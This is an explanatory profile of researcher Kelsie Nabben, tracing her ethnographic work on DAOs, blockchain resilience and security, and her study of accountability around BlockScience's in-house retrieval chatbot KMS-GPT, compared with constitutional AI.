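# Kelsie Nabben's research career: from blockchain communities to AI governance

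## Nabben's positions, institutions and field

Kelsie Nabben is an ethnographer and Research Fellow at RMIT University in Melbourne, Australia, who studies how groups build, run and govern digital systems. Most of her work is about blockchain communities, which are online groups that manage shared software and money. Since 2023 she has also written about large language models, programs that answer prompts by predicting what text comes next.

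Nabben's work is useful when an organisation sets up an AI system for its own members and somebody has to decide what goes into it, who may use it and who answers for its mistakes. Much of the writing on AI governance is about laboratories and legislatures instead. Nabben came to this subject after years of watching online groups write rules for themselves and hand some of those rules over to software. In September 2023, three months before she completed a doctorate on blockchain, she published "Constituting an AI" in her newsletter, *Kelsie*. The post drew lessons about accountability from an experiment with a language model.

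### Blockchains, DAOs and digital ethnography

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep under common rules, with no single owner. The Australian trade outlet FST Media describes it as a public ledger that can record a digital asset and track where it came from. In the basic design, each computer holds a copy. When somebody submits an entry, such as a payment, the computers check it against the rules and add it in a block with other entries. Each block carries a digital fingerprint of the one before. If someone altered an old entry, its block would no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next one, and the other computers would reject the altered copy.

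A blockchain can store programs as well as records, including smart contracts, which carry out their terms automatically once certain conditions are met. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that holds money and makes decisions partly through such programs. Members usually hold tokens, units that the blockchain records as theirs, and in many DAOs a token lets its holder make proposals and vote. According to the World Economic Forum's *DAOs for Impact* (2023), DAO treasuries held about $18.4 billion in June 2023, more than $10 billion of it in the five largest.

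In an invented example, a DAO has 1,000 tokens and a treasury of $100,000. A member proposes paying $5,000 to a team that maintains a free software library. The proposal gives the amount and the recipient's address, and voting stays open for five days. Under the group's rules, at least 200 tokens must take part and a majority of those must be in favour. Two members with 150 tokens between them vote for the proposal, and forty members with a total of 110 tokens vote against it. The proposal passes, and the smart contract sends the money without a treasurer's signature.

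Real DAOs have tried various ways around this. GoodDollar DAO, which pays a daily basic income in its own currency, has a separate voting token that nobody can trade or sell. Half of the voting tokens go to the scheme's funders and half to the people who receive the income. Low turnout is another common problem. Gitcoin DAO, one of the three cases in Nabben's thesis, had reported giving out roughly $50 million to 3,715 projects by mid-2023. It uses "health cards" to track how actively its stewards vote.

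The blockchain in the invented example would record the vote exactly but show almost nothing about the reasons for the result. The two large holders might have settled the matter on a call the week before, or the forty might have been objecting to the team and not to the payment. To find out, a researcher has to ask or to have been there. This is the reason to use digital ethnography, which means studying a group by taking part in its online life over time, through chats, calls and interviews. In *What is Resilience?*, Nabben (2022) argued that ethnography can reveal the hidden and undocumented relations on which infrastructure depends. She presented it as a complement to engineering studies of whether a system holds up, and drew on Susan Leigh Star, an ethnographer of information infrastructure.

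Ethnographers know a few groups well but can say less about others. They also depend on a group's members for access, and after a year or two in its chat channels they are to some degree members themselves. This matters especially when reading Nabben's work, because she has had working ties to several of the groups and firms she writes about.

### The doctorate at RMIT

Nabben completed her doctorate in December 2023, according to ADM+S's *Dr Kelsie Nabben*. ADM+S is the Australian Research Council's Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, which has nodes at several universities, including RMIT. Its researchers study how software that makes or shapes decisions affects people and institutions. This covers both a DAO's voting program and a company's chatbot, so Nabben has been able to move from studying one to studying the other without changing centres.

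ADM+S funded Nabben's doctorate with a scholarship. Her supervisors were Ellie Rennie and Chris Berg, both of RMIT, and her thesis asked how far decentralised technologies help their users adapt to threats and opportunities. RMIT later gave her a Vice-Chancellor's prize for research engagement and impact, according to her RMIT University staff profile, *Kelsie Nabben*.

During these years she also belonged to two other RMIT centres. The Blockchain Innovation Hub, which Berg co-directed with Jason Potts, does social and economic research on blockchains. Noema's *Kelsie Nabben*, a short biography published with one of her articles in December 2021, described her as a researcher there on the social outcomes of decentralised technologies. Members of the other centre, the Digital Ethnography Research Centre, study digital life by taking part in it. Both affiliations fit her thesis, which used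 ethnography to study blockchains.

She seems to have gained access to the field largely from outside the university. Her biography on Platform.coop, a site about cooperatively owned online platforms, dates from her time as a doctoral scholar. It describes her as an active participant in several blockchain protocols, DAOs and research groups, including Metagov, BlockScience and the Smart Contract Research Forum. CoinDesk's *Kelsie Nabben*, from the same period, also lists the DAO Research Collective. CoinDesk, a digital currency news site, published her opinion pieces too, including one on Friends With Benefits, a social club that runs as a DAO.

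The closest of these ties was with BlockScience, an engineering firm founded by Michael Zargham, where Nabben did both contract work and fieldwork. The firm published her tool for mapping the vulnerabilities of DAOs on its blog in 2021, and Jessica Zartler, one of its staff, gave her editorial feedback on *What is Resilience?* the next year. On her own blog, Nabben gave her affiliation as "RMIT University + BlockScience". In February 2023, while still working on her doctorate, she published a post there about adding computational methods to ethnography, written with Zargham and her thesis supervisor, Rennie.

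### Florence, and the return to Melbourne

Nabben's next post was in Italy, through the Max Weber Programme for researchers who have recently finished a doctorate. The programme is run by the European University Institute, a postgraduate and research university outside Florence. The institute's *Max Weber Alumni Bio* lists Nabben in the 2023/2024 cohort, at the Robert Schuman Centre for Advanced Studies.

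The fellowship appears to have begun before she finished her doctorate. *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of unsolved questions about DAOs, lists her under both RMIT and the European University Institute in October 2023, two months before she completed the degree. That same month, she and Primavera De Filippi published a piece on simulated attacks as security training. De Filippi, a legal scholar at the French research agency CNRS and at Harvard, was the person she worked with during the fellowship.

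De Filippi's project, BlockchainGov, examines the claim, often made by enthusiasts, that blockchains remove the need to trust anyone. According to *In Blockchain We Trust(Less)*, on the European Commission's research database CORDIS, a loss of trust in states, banks and social media platforms encouraged people to build applications that would allegedly work without trust. Even if a blockchain has no owner, somebody still writes the code, decides on changes and steps in when money goes missing. Within the project, Nabben studied accountability in settings where people govern themselves through private rules instead of relying on the state. She carried the term over into her work on AI, where it means the ability of those who set up an algorithm to accept responsibility for its actions and be held to account.

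One of the project's joint publications is a report on "polycentric" blockchain governance, meaning governance with several independent decision-making centres. It presents six case studies, two of them on Ethereum, a blockchain that many DAOs use. *The BlockchainGov Newsletter #23* (BlockchainGov, 2025) lists Nabben as one of the report's six authors, with De Filippi first.

Nabben completed the Max Weber fellowship in 2024 and became a Research Fellow at RMIT on 1 February 2025. In the months between, she published mainly on security. In August 2024 she wrote about a code of conduct for "white hat" hackers, who break into systems to protect them, and in October she released a template for emergency drills. Her speaker page for Devcon, an Ethereum conference, lists a session with Isaac Patka on how to run such drills.

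Nabben's RMIT post is again at ADM+S. Her staff profile links to a project there on the use of automated knowledge in organisations, which is closer to her AI research than to her thesis. She has also kept her tie to Italy, and the European University Institute's page *Kelsie Nabben* now lists her as a Visiting Fellow at the Schuman Centre. She did not change jobs in 2026, and a separate ADM+S staff page, *Dr Kelsie Nabben*, still lists her as a Research Fellow at its RMIT node. Her open-access book on blockchain security came out that year.

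Alongside these jobs, Nabben has taken part in Metagov, a research network on how online communities govern themselves. Its participants work elsewhere. Noema described her as a regular contributor in December 2021. She was still presenting to the network in 2026, when she launched the security book at a seminar that its organisers announced in Metagov's *Blockchain Security*. Her involvement therefore spans part of the doctorate, the fellowship in Italy and the present post.

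These circles overlap closely. *Open Problems in DAOs* lists both of her supervisors as authors, along with De Filippi, Zargham and Potts. It gives Rennie's affiliations as RMIT and Metagov, and Zargham's as BlockScience, the Vienna University of Economics and Business, and Metagov. These connections put Nabben in an excellent position to get access to people's meetings, and they probably explain how she could observe a working company chatbot as early as 2023. But the people who supervised her, gave her access and wrote papers with her all belong to one fairly small field. Her accounts are strongest as reports of what insiders do and think. A second source from outside the circle would help in judging whether those insiders are right about their own systems.

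### Policy and industry roles

By December 2021 Nabben was a board director of Blockchain Australia. CoinDesk's *Blockchain Australia Lands Former BlackRock Director as New CEO* (2022) describes the organisation as the national industry body, which advocates for "appropriate regulation and policy". Her current profiles at RMIT and in Florence do not mention the seat. It is a relevant interest because, for part of her doctorate, she helped direct a body that lobbied on the technology she was studying. But her research does not read as promotion, and she found in her thesis that people who run their own infrastructure can create new vulnerabilities by doing so.

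RMIT also credits her with contributions to "an Australian Federal blockchain working group", without naming it. It could be any of four groups the federal government set up after publishing its National Blockchain Roadmap in February 2020. The groups on supply chains and credentialing (the checking of qualifications) were set up in August that year, and those on cybersecurity and regulatory compliance in October. According to Technology Decisions' *Two working groups established for Aussie blockchain roadmap* (2020), the October groups were to examine how developed each use of blockchain was, its potential value and the technical or legal barriers to it, and to report first findings to a steering committee in early 2021.

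Nabben's institutions were well represented in this process. Berg and Potts co-chaired the credentialing group, according to GovTech Review's *National Blockchain Roadmap working groups formed*. They also sat on the steering committee, and Sadler's *Govt blockchain working groups get to work* lists Steve Vallas, chief executive of Blockchain Australia, as another member. Nabben may have been in the credentialing group, because of Berg, or the cybersecurity group, because of her research interests, but both are guesses. There is no public record of what she wrote or argued for in the group.

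Her part in the World Economic Forum's work on DAOs is also hard to measure. The Forum and the Wharton School's Blockchain and Digital Asset Project (BDAP) produced guidance on DAOs for officials and company leaders. An international group of experts had worked on it since January 2022, according to Wharton BDAP's *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations Beyond the Hype Released*, which announced the first paper. That paper, published in June 2022, classified DAOs by their purpose and how they pursue it. The World Economic Forum's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Toolkit* followed on 17 January 2023, with resources on operations, governance, law and policy for developers and policymakers.

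RMIT says that Nabben helped develop the toolkits. More than 100 experts contributed to the January 2023 toolkit, so her part may have been anything from drafting a chapter to commenting on a call, and it would be wrong to treat the Forum's recommendations as hers. *DAOs for Impact*, the Forum's later paper, does not list her as a contributor.

Her own policy writing is a better guide to what she thinks. APO's *Kelsie Nabben*, a listing in an Australian library of policy research, includes two items. The first is a report on how people in Melbourne use digital technology and what infrastructure a "digital CBD", a digital version of the central business district, would need. The second is a working paper on whether a DAO could serve as a data trust, a body that looks after data on behalf of the people it concerns. The DAO's members would decide what happens to shared data instead of shared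 money, which is already close to the problem of a group deciding which of its documents a language model may use.

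## Blockchain research: the doctorate and the book on security

Nabben's thesis, *Decentralised Technologies: 'Self-Infrastructuring' Resilience*, examines the conditions under which blockchains and similar systems help their users cope with threats. According to ADM+S, much of the earlier research dealt with technical risks such as cyber attacks and offered little evidence on how people build and use these systems. Nabben studied three cases: Gitcoin DAO, which crowdfunds grants for free software; Kong Land, a self-styled "crypto state" that makes open microchips; and the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), which shares files without relying on one server. Her later work on accountability and security also examines the people who do the work that code was supposed to make unnecessary.

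### Resilience and self-infrastructuring

In her 2022 essay on resilience, Nabben looked to ecology for a definition that covered people as well as technology. Engineers often ask whether a system keeps running when one part fails. The ecologist C. S. Holling had distinguished between a system whose performance stays constant and one whose internal relationships survive a shock, as when a forest burns and grows back as a forest. A blockchain could run without a fault while the DAO that used it fell apart over money. Nabben therefore counts a group as resilient if it can adapt or transform when it meets threats, weaknesses or opportunities.

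She acknowledged that some critics find the concept too ambiguous to be useful, and that others argue it helps to justify free-market policies. The second objection applies directly to her own subject, because a community that looks after its own systems may get no help from anyone else.

The rest of her framework comes from infrastructure studies, whose researchers hold that an infrastructure's purpose emerges as people use it. Susan Leigh Star and Geoffrey Bowker used "infrastructuring" for the continuing work of designing, building, running, governing and maintaining an infrastructure. Nabben added "self" for cases where people do some or all of this work on their own infrastructure, under rules set in advance. P2P Foundation's *How to Infrastructure Through Prefigurative Self-Infrastructuring* reproduces part of her 2023 article on the subject, in which she applied the term to all of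 Web3, a general name for online services that use blockchains to record who owns what.

### How Gitcoin DAO took over its own platform

Nabben and Zargham (2022) followed Gitcoin for more than a year as it changed from a founder-led platform into a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). They wrote their paper, *The Ethnography of a 'Decentralized Autonomous Organization' (DAO)*, for EPIC, a conference on ethnography in industry.

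Fake identities were a major threat to Gitcoin, which tops up donations from a matching fund. Its formula, called quadratic funding, adds up the square roots of the donations and squares the total. If one person gives $100, the result is $100, so the fund adds nothing. If 100 people give $1 each, the result is $10,000, so the match is $9,900 before the platform scales all awards to fit the money available. This rewards broad support, but one person could claim the same match by splitting $100 among 100 fake accounts, a tactic known as a sybil attack.

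To hand over control, Gitcoin's founders gave voting tokens to people who had already used the platform. Holders could vote directly or lend their votes to "stewards". The core team and venture capital investors also received substantial allocations. One co-founder then announced on Twitter that questions about Gitcoin should go to the DAO. The new voters were responsible for a treasury of $64 million, and their first vote was on whether pineapple is a legitimate pizza topping. It drew 1,134 votes, just under 55% of them in favour. Nabben and Zargham enjoyed the joke but found the situation "terrifying".

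Members next had to organise the labour. The DAO had no system for tracking or rewarding the people who did its daily work, so voters had much more power than workers. Nabben posted about the problem on the members' forum. The DAO reorganised into "sub-DAOs" for jobs such as fraud detection and marketing. Each sub-DAO managed its own work but answered to the governors for its budget.

They also had to run their own defences. During a funding round, Zargham's engineers introduced a machine-learning system that flagged likely fake accounts. A written policy set out which steps the software would handle and which people would handle. The engineers then gradually passed the system to the DAO's fraud group. By then, people who relied on the platform had votes in it, had changed its structure and were operating part of its security.

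The DAO also had new problems. A spending decision now went from chat to a forum, then to a voting application and finally to a multi-signature wallet, where a small group had to approve the payment by hand. The DAO had no constitution, and skilled newcomers had no clear way to get involved. Nabben and Zargham concluded that the significant threats came from inside the DAO. Members depended less on the founders, but they now depended on each other's attention and on a few signers. This is what Nabben means when she says that self-infrastructuring can add vulnerabilities as well as protect against them.

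The fraud system is the clearest example of something that kept working. But Zargham's own firm built it, and he and Nabben give no before-and-after fraud rates. Their evidence that the DAO struggled to organise itself is more convincing, because it goes against the interests of people who had worked with the founders for months.

### Kong Land and IPFS

Kong Land's members wanted control of the hardware too. A digital wallet depends on the chip inside the device, and most people cannot check how the manufacturer designed it. The founders had already made Kong Cash, physical notes whose chips linked them to cryptocurrency in a smart contract. They then issued "citizen" tokens to build a community around open chips. Cameron Robertson (2022), in *Building the First Crypto State with KONG Land*, reported that hundreds of citizens were working on more than a dozen projects, and that the group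 had a new chip despite the chip shortage.

Robertson was promoting the project, so this is weak evidence of how well it worked, but it fits Nabben's conclusion that self-infrastructuring requires attention to hardware as well as software. It also suggests that a group that designs its own chip may still need someone else's factory to make it, and that it can't solve a shortage with a token vote.

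IPFS deals with a different kind of dependence. An ordinary web address gives a file's location, so the link stops working if the server there goes down. An IPFS address is derived from the file's contents, so any computer that holds a copy can supply it, and the recipient can check that nobody has altered it. But the file remains available only as long as somebody stores a copy.

In *IPFS Research Project*, Nabben (2021) proposed to study what resilience meant to people who relied on IPFS, through about ten interviews and observation of online channels. Nabben wanted to include one community that faced a serious threat. Protocol Labs, the company behind IPFS, would help choose the communities, list people to interview and make introductions where it could. The budget was a $60,000 doctoral fellowship, payable in FIL, the cryptocurrency of a related storage network. These were plans, and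 the terms may have changed. Still, an arrangement like this makes it easier to reach active users than people who tried the system and gave up, and it would have given Nabben a financial interest in the company's success.

ADM+S summarises the findings for the three cases together. Communities considered an infrastructure resilient only if they could take part in self-infrastructuring. Resilience broke down when they didn't do this work, or when the technical side and the social rules did not fit together. Self-infrastructuring also took a lot of time and commitment, and many groups had not worked out how to do it in a decentralised way. The detailed accounts of Kong Land and IPFS are in the thesis, which Nabben made free to read in August 2025.

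In a later chapter, *Entering the Field of Web3*, Nabben (2024) explained why maintenance is especially awkward for these groups. Older networks such as the web rely on standards bodies and a good deal of bureaucracy for upkeep. Web3 communities want to avoid central bureaucracies, but their systems also need long-term maintenance. She presented this as an unsolved contradiction.

### What an ethnographer inside a DAO can establish

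Nabben could not join Gitcoin DAO just by reading its forum, because part of the voting site was open only to token holders. Zargham had received tokens for his past use of the platform. Nabben asked contacts in the project for interviews until one offered her tokens in a Telegram chat. She got in through a favour, although DAO members describe their systems as open to anyone who follows the rules.

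She and Zargham then mapped the organisation, listing its purpose, the groups involved, the threats they faced and their weak points. They recorded how people responded at three levels (individuals, the group and the wider field) and compared what people had intended with what happened. Nabben also joined team calls, took part in votes and interviewed members. The last step was to report the findings to the DAO and see whether anything changed.

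This is a good way to find out whether a group runs as its members claim. At Gitcoin DAO, Nabben and Zargham saw that people did much of the administration that DAO enthusiasts often talk about replacing with code. They also saw that private conversations were sometimes necessary to get a public vote through.

It is much harder to learn from one DAO which rules help DAOs in general to last. In *Governance impacts of blockchain-based decentralized autonomous organizations*, Rikken, Janssen and Kwee used data on 220 DAOs to examine how accountability, voting and incentives affected the DAOs' long-term viability. A study of that size can reveal patterns that Nabben's can't, although it would probably miss the private conversations. An ethnographer also can't rerun the year without the sub-DAOs to see whether Gitcoin DAO would have done worse.

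Nabben's presence complicates this further, because the researchers were trying to improve the DAO while they studied it. By their own account, some of their design suggestions became very important to it and others had no effect. Their map received 11 heart emojis on the forum but little discussion. They left open how to measure an ethnographer's effect on a DAO, so it is difficult to say how much they contributed to the adaptation they observed.

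Nabben describes how absorbing this work became. She recounts questioning a well-known cryptographer through messages attached to tiny cryptocurrency payments, and having to explain that she needed a signed consent form before an interview. Projects invited her to "speak, write, participate, govern, steward, and advise". She also sought money on Gitcoin for a general-interest book about self-infrastructuring. Gitcoin's *(BOOK PROJECT) Self-Infrastructuring* lists $73.60 in donations.

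### Accountability between Lido and Ethereum

In her post-doctoral work, Nabben examined what happens when one self-governing group grows large enough to endanger another. In *Accountability protocols?*, Nabben and De Filippi (2024) studied the Ethereum blockchain and Lido, a service that runs on it.

Ethereum relies on validators, computers that check transactions. To run one, a person must lock up, or "stake", 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. The owner earns rewards but can lose the stake if the validator misbehaves. Lido lets people with less money pool their ether. Its operators run the validators, and each depositor gets a tradable token called stETH. When Nabben and De Filippi wrote, Lido had about 30% of all staked ether, and 37 operators ran its validators. Danny Ryan, an Ethereum developer, had warned that such a small group could collude, and advised people not to put money into any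 staking service with more than 25% of all staked ether.

Lido's DAO voted against limiting its share. Its supporters argued that more centralised companies would simply take its place. The DAO instead considered giving stETH holders a veto, known as Dual Governance. Only holders of another token, LDO, could vote on Lido's decisions. Under one version of the proposal, objections from 5% of stETH holders would extend a vote, and 15% could block the decision until the two sides negotiated. If the talks failed, depositors could withdraw their ether together.

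A veto like this gives Ethereum's supporters some power over Lido, but Nabben and De Filippi pointed out that a competitor could also buy enough stETH to hold up decisions it disliked. The designers left deadlocks to a committee, so even a mechanism meant to enforce accountability through code depended on human judgment in the hardest cases. Ordinary Ethereum users had no direct say unless they acquired stETH. Nabben and De Filippi called them "consumers of accountability" because they depend on protections that other people design.

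That last finding is the most useful one outside blockchain, where the people a system affects most may also have no part in deciding who is accountable for it. The study relies on public posts, votes, talks and code, so readers can check more of it than of the Gitcoin work. The authors disclose that one of them had earlier done contract research funded by a Lido grant.

### *Decentralised Digital Security*

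Much of Nabben's recent work concerns the Security Alliance (SEAL), a non-profit whose members help blockchain projects prepare for and respond to attacks. She has written about drills and rules for white hat hackers, and in April 2024 she published a piece about a centre where security teams could share information on threats. SEAL is a central case in her book, *Decentralised Digital Security: Code, Crisis, Community*, which Manchester University Press published in April 2026.

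Nabben (2026) argues in *Decentralised Digital Security E-book Out Now (Open Access)* that blockchain security depends on an improvised network of people as well as on sound code. The network includes white hat hackers, software teams, investigators, exchanges and traditional authorities. Its members trace stolen money, try to get it frozen, negotiate with attackers and sometimes rescue funds before a thief can take them. The book also covers physical attacks, including kidnappings linked to cryptocurrency.

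The approach is similar to that of the thesis, but the pace is faster. According to BlockchainGov (2026), Nabben did years of fieldwork with engineers and volunteers, often during major incidents. An ethnographer who is present during an incident can see who trusts whom and who has the authority to pause a system, details that people may tidy up afterwards. Speaking at a SEAL event, Nabben (2026) said in *Security Between the Code* that failures tend to arise where code, incentives and institutions meet. She supported continued investment in better wallets and tools, but thought the field gave too little attention to matters such as rewards for white hats and the format of incident reports.

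The February 2025 theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, is Nabben's main case study of a large emergency. Attackers took about $1.5 billion from a multi-signature wallet, the same type of safeguard that Gitcoin DAO used for its treasury. These wallets are designed so that a thief would have to fool or corrupt several people at once. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explained on the day that the signers had seen what looked like a routine transaction on their screens and approved a different one. The security firm initially thought the attackers had compromised the signers' devices. Later forensic reports, discussed in Helen Ye's *The Bybit Hack*, traced the attack to credentials stolen from a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software.

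In the Bybit theft, the blockchain carried out a properly signed instruction that the signers had never meant to give. This supports Nabben's view that checking the code on the blockchain isn't enough. But better technology could also have helped, such as a separate device that showed each signer the real transaction. Bybit is also a company with its own staff and management, so it is an imperfect test of how a decentralised group handles a crisis. The case is more persuasive on what happens after a theft, when nobody can reverse the payment and the victim needs help from exchanges and investigators who have no common boss.

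It is uncertain how well these networks work overall. Nabben put cryptocurrency losses from attacks in April 2026, the month of publication, at about $651 million, while BlockchainGov reported more than $635 million across 28 incidents. The problem is serious, but neither these totals nor fieldwork among the responders can establish how much more would have been lost without them.

The book's early praise comes mostly from people with a connection to it. BlockchainGov, the research group Nabben worked with in Florence, called it a "landmark". The publisher's endorsement is promotional, and no independent review seems to have appeared by December 2026. The Ethereum Foundation supported the book through a security programme, and Nabben helped produce SEAL's training material before she published her account of it. A reviewer from outside the field could check whether victims, and the hackers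 who chose not to join SEAL, describe its work as Nabben does.

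## From DAOs to AI: the study of a company chatbot

In 2023 Nabben began to ask who sets the rules for language models and who has to explain when something goes wrong, as she had been asking about DAOs. She found a case close at hand at BlockScience, where staff were connecting a chatbot to the company's own files. Several of the ideas she used to study it came from blockchain governance.

### Constitutions, voting bots and a self-running cabin

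Gitcoin DAO had no constitution, but by 2023 a growing number of blockchain communities were writing one. *What Constitutes a Constitution?*, which Nabben wrote with Zargham, Alston and a fourth author, argued that these communities made too little use of existing knowledge of the structure and function of constitutions. Nabben later described the paper's subject as rules that define a boundary, which is broader than a statement of shared ideals. In a DAO, such rules might settle who counts as a member and what a member's vote can change. She relied on this broader meaning when she criticised the "constitutions" that AI companies write for their models.

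Some people in DAOs were already delegating votes to AI. Valory, a software company, built the Governatooorr, a delegate that used ChatGPT to vote on behalf of token holders. According to Delphi Digital's *Enter the Governatooorr*, a user gave it tokens and chose either a "good" or a "chaotic" setting. Several software agents then asked ChatGPT about each proposal. Because ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question, the agents had to agree on one.

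This removes occasional stray answers, but not errors ChatGPT makes every time in interpreting a proposal. And if the delegate voted to waste a DAO's treasury, the token holder, Valory and OpenAI could blame one another. On 9 November 2023, Nabben and Zargham published a post on guardrails for the Governatooorr and the practicalities of introducing automated agents into governance.

Others have since taken the idea further. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built an AI voter, ran it on more than 3,000 real proposals in a simulation and compared its choices with people's votes. Event Horizon, which runs a shared voting pool in the DAO of the Arbitrum blockchain network, uses AI agents in real votes. It explained in its forum post *Event Horizon Updates* that somebody had used the pool for trolling, and that AI agents would now cast all of its votes. Members can still tell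 their agent how to vote.

*Decentralised Governance for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nabben, Wang and Zargham, 2024) considers the same problem in a building. A researcher at ETH Zurich designed no1s1 ("no-one's-one"), a wooden meditation cabin with its own cryptocurrency wallet. The charge in its solar battery determines how long a visitor can stay. At 80%, a visitor can book more than two hours. The visitor pays a deposit, usually one unit of test currency in the trials, and receives a QR code. A camera at the cabin reads the code, the software checks the payment on the blockchain, and the door unlocks.

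If the cabin's software only maximised revenue, it would push up occupancy and prices and spend as little as possible on cleaning and repairs. Nabben and colleagues therefore wanted human governors who could add other goals, such as sustainability. They suggested giving a say to the people who pay for, use and maintain the cabin, probably in some combination, but did not test any arrangement. They also separated "tactical" autonomy, which concerns how a system carries out its functions, from "strategic" autonomy, which is about how it makes decisions. Zargham applied much the same distinction to AI during the chatbot project. In his view, an AI system could pursue goals but not set them, so people remained responsible for choosing them.

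### How KMS-GPT answered a question

BlockScience's staff had already turned many of the company's files into a searchable database. On a call, Nabben told Orion Reed, who led the project, that she didn't use it. If she needed the travel policy, she asked a colleague. Later in the call she suggested an interface like ChatGPT. Two days later Reed and three colleagues had put a bot in Slack, the company's chat application, though it couldn't answer questions yet. They named it KMS-GPT, after "knowledge management system".

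The journal *Data & Policy* published Nabben's full study of the experiment, *AI as a constituted system*, in 2024, the year after her newsletter post. She asked how to make large language models more accountable to their users. With ethics approval from her university, she collected Slack threads and recordings of calls, interviewed staff, joined meetings and used the bot herself. She described herself as both an insider, because she belonged to the organisation, and an outsider, because she was a social scientist among engineers.

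Staff asked KMS-GPT questions such as "what is self-infrastructuring?", Nabben's term from her blockchain research. The team had already collected blog posts, internal discussions and policy documents, converted the text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and stored them in a database. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, so a question about getting money back for a flight can lead to a document on "travel reimbursement" even if they share no words.

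When a question arrived in Slack, the software converted it into numbers too and searched for the closest passages. OpenAI's GPT-4 then received the question and passages and wrote a reply, which the bot posted in the channel. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The alternative was fine-tuning, or training the model further on the company's documents, which would have changed its parameters. Reed thought that would be very expensive for little gain. With retrieval, the team could add a new policy to the database without changing the model. Nabben sometimes writes that they "trained" the model on company data, but the process she describes mainly changed what it could look up.

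Staff often put the same question to KMS-GPT and ordinary ChatGPT to compare their answers. ChatGPT replied that the term "self-infrastructuring" wasn't well defined or widely used as of September 2021, when its training data ended. After the team added more material to KMS-GPT, it connected the term with Web3 and described communities that help to create, organise and own their digital infrastructure. Its answer did not cite its source, Nabben's own article.

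So retrieval worked here, since it let the bot use a text that ChatGPT had never seen. But the answer was easy to check because the person who coined the term was there to judge it. A new employee asking about an unfamiliar policy would find it much harder to spot a mistake, especially without a source to check.

### What went wrong, and what the company did about it

Reed later added up to five source references under each answer. He warned colleagues that these were raw search results and could look irrelevant. Readers could see what the search had found, but they still had to work out whether the answer followed from it.

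KMS-GPT also made things up. Reed asked it about computer-aided governance, a central idea in BlockScience's research, and got a reasonable definition. When he asked for more detail, the bot answered as though he had asked about its own abilities, and said it was constantly learning and improving. Retrieval doesn't change a model's parameters, so that claim was false as well as irrelevant. Reed then repeated the term, and Nabben considers the third answer accurate, but it is mostly about government bodies and citizens and reads like something ordinary ChatGPT could have written. Without an agreed way to grade answers, it is hard to say whether the bot had improved or just returned to the subject.

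Putting the bot inside Slack caused another problem. The database included the company's open Slack channels, so everything KMS-GPT posted there became material for later answers. It could find and repeat an old reply, so an early mistake could later look like company knowledge. Reed and Zargham discussed letting staff mark answers with red or green emojis, which would push inaccurate text further away in the search.

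For a while KMS-GPT ran on Reed's laptop, so nobody could use it when the laptop was closed. Colleagues sometimes learned afterwards that the bot had been unavailable because he was on a train. It could be slow even when he was at his desk. After five and a half minutes, one request for a short blog post had produced only "Getting ready to dance…"

The chief operating officer, Nick Hirannet, was more concerned about confidentiality. The bot was already running when he asked what data the team had put into it and whether this might break any agreements with clients. The team had sensibly limited the data to files that weren't tied to client projects, meeting recordings that staff could share, open Slack channels, public code and published writing.

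The company's Operations Council, which oversees its daily running, then asked for a staff policy on language models. The policy disclosed that part of it had been drafted with ChatGPT. It encouraged staff to use language models where they would help, but told them to protect confidential information, cite the tools in public work and review every output before sharing it. Staff were not to use KMS-GPT for client projects or public material during the experiment. The draft left some questions open, including whether the same rules should apply to computer code and whether KMS-GPT needed different rules from ChatGPT.

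### Who is accountable for a chatbot

Nabben starts from a definition of accountability by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. An actor has to explain its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A chatbot doesn't fit this definition well because it can't face consequences as a person or a company can, so Nabben places accountability with the people who constitute the algorithm.

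At BlockScience this usually meant the Operations Council asked Reed to explain the bot's behaviour. If KMS-GPT produced a bad answer, Reed had to find out why and his team had to fix it. Nabben concluded that people were still accountable to each other, with AI as an intermediary.

She divides the work into technical, social and institutional accountability. Technical accountability requires developers to build systems that others can inspect, so that someone can trace an answer back to the data and process behind it. The bot's source links were an early attempt at this. For social accountability, developers need to find out what the people affected consider acceptable and involve them in the design. BlockScience's staff took part by testing the bot and commenting on the draft policy.

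Institutional accountability concerns who has authority and what they can do with it. The technical team met weekly and the wider team monthly. If a person misused KMS-GPT, the Operations Council could start an emergency response, ask for a written report and call a review meeting. If the bot caused problems, the technical team could restrict its data, change the server settings or switch it off. Nabben adds that organisations also need outside rules and regulators, because a company can't be the only judge of its own conduct.

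This is what she means by AI as a constituted system. GPT-4 was one part of KMS-GPT, along with the database, the people with access, the budget, the staff policy and the law. Changing any of these can change how the system behaves. For example, removing a file from the database may do more to fix a confidentiality problem than adding a sentence to the model's instructions.

### Her objection to constitutional AI

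Nabben contrasts her approach with constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. In the original version, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and revises it. Anthropic trains the model on the revisions. The model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and Anthropic uses its choices for further training. The method relies less on human raters, and anyone can read the principles.

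Nabben objects that a list of principles covers too little of the system. It doesn't determine, for example, who can see a company's data or who can turn off the server. She also doubts that a company can write one set of values for everybody. Anthropic had polled about 1,000 Americans on what principles a model should follow, and Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, had proposed that small groups of citizens deliberate over AI constitutions. She thinks such exercises can show what people want from a model but don't establish who is accountable when it behaves differently.

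But constitutional AI is a way of training a model, which BlockScience's methods couldn't do. The company could choose what GPT-4 looked up and tell staff what not to ask. How GPT-4 responded when somebody asked anyway depended largely on OpenAI's training. A company that uses someone else's model needs both approaches because they deal with different parts of the system.

Companies also have good reasons to put a model's principles in writing. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that lay people can read an AI constitution and that a company can amend it as the public's wishes change. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, argued that a public document lets people see what a company is trying to make its model do, and object. Carlsmith helped write Anthropic's constitution but was speaking for himself. BlockScience's policy, by contrast,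 was internal.

Nathan Schneider, who later wrote a paper with Nabben, had assumed that online communities needed predictable underlying software to govern themselves. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, he too reconsiders, with some reluctance, because of the progress of AI agents.

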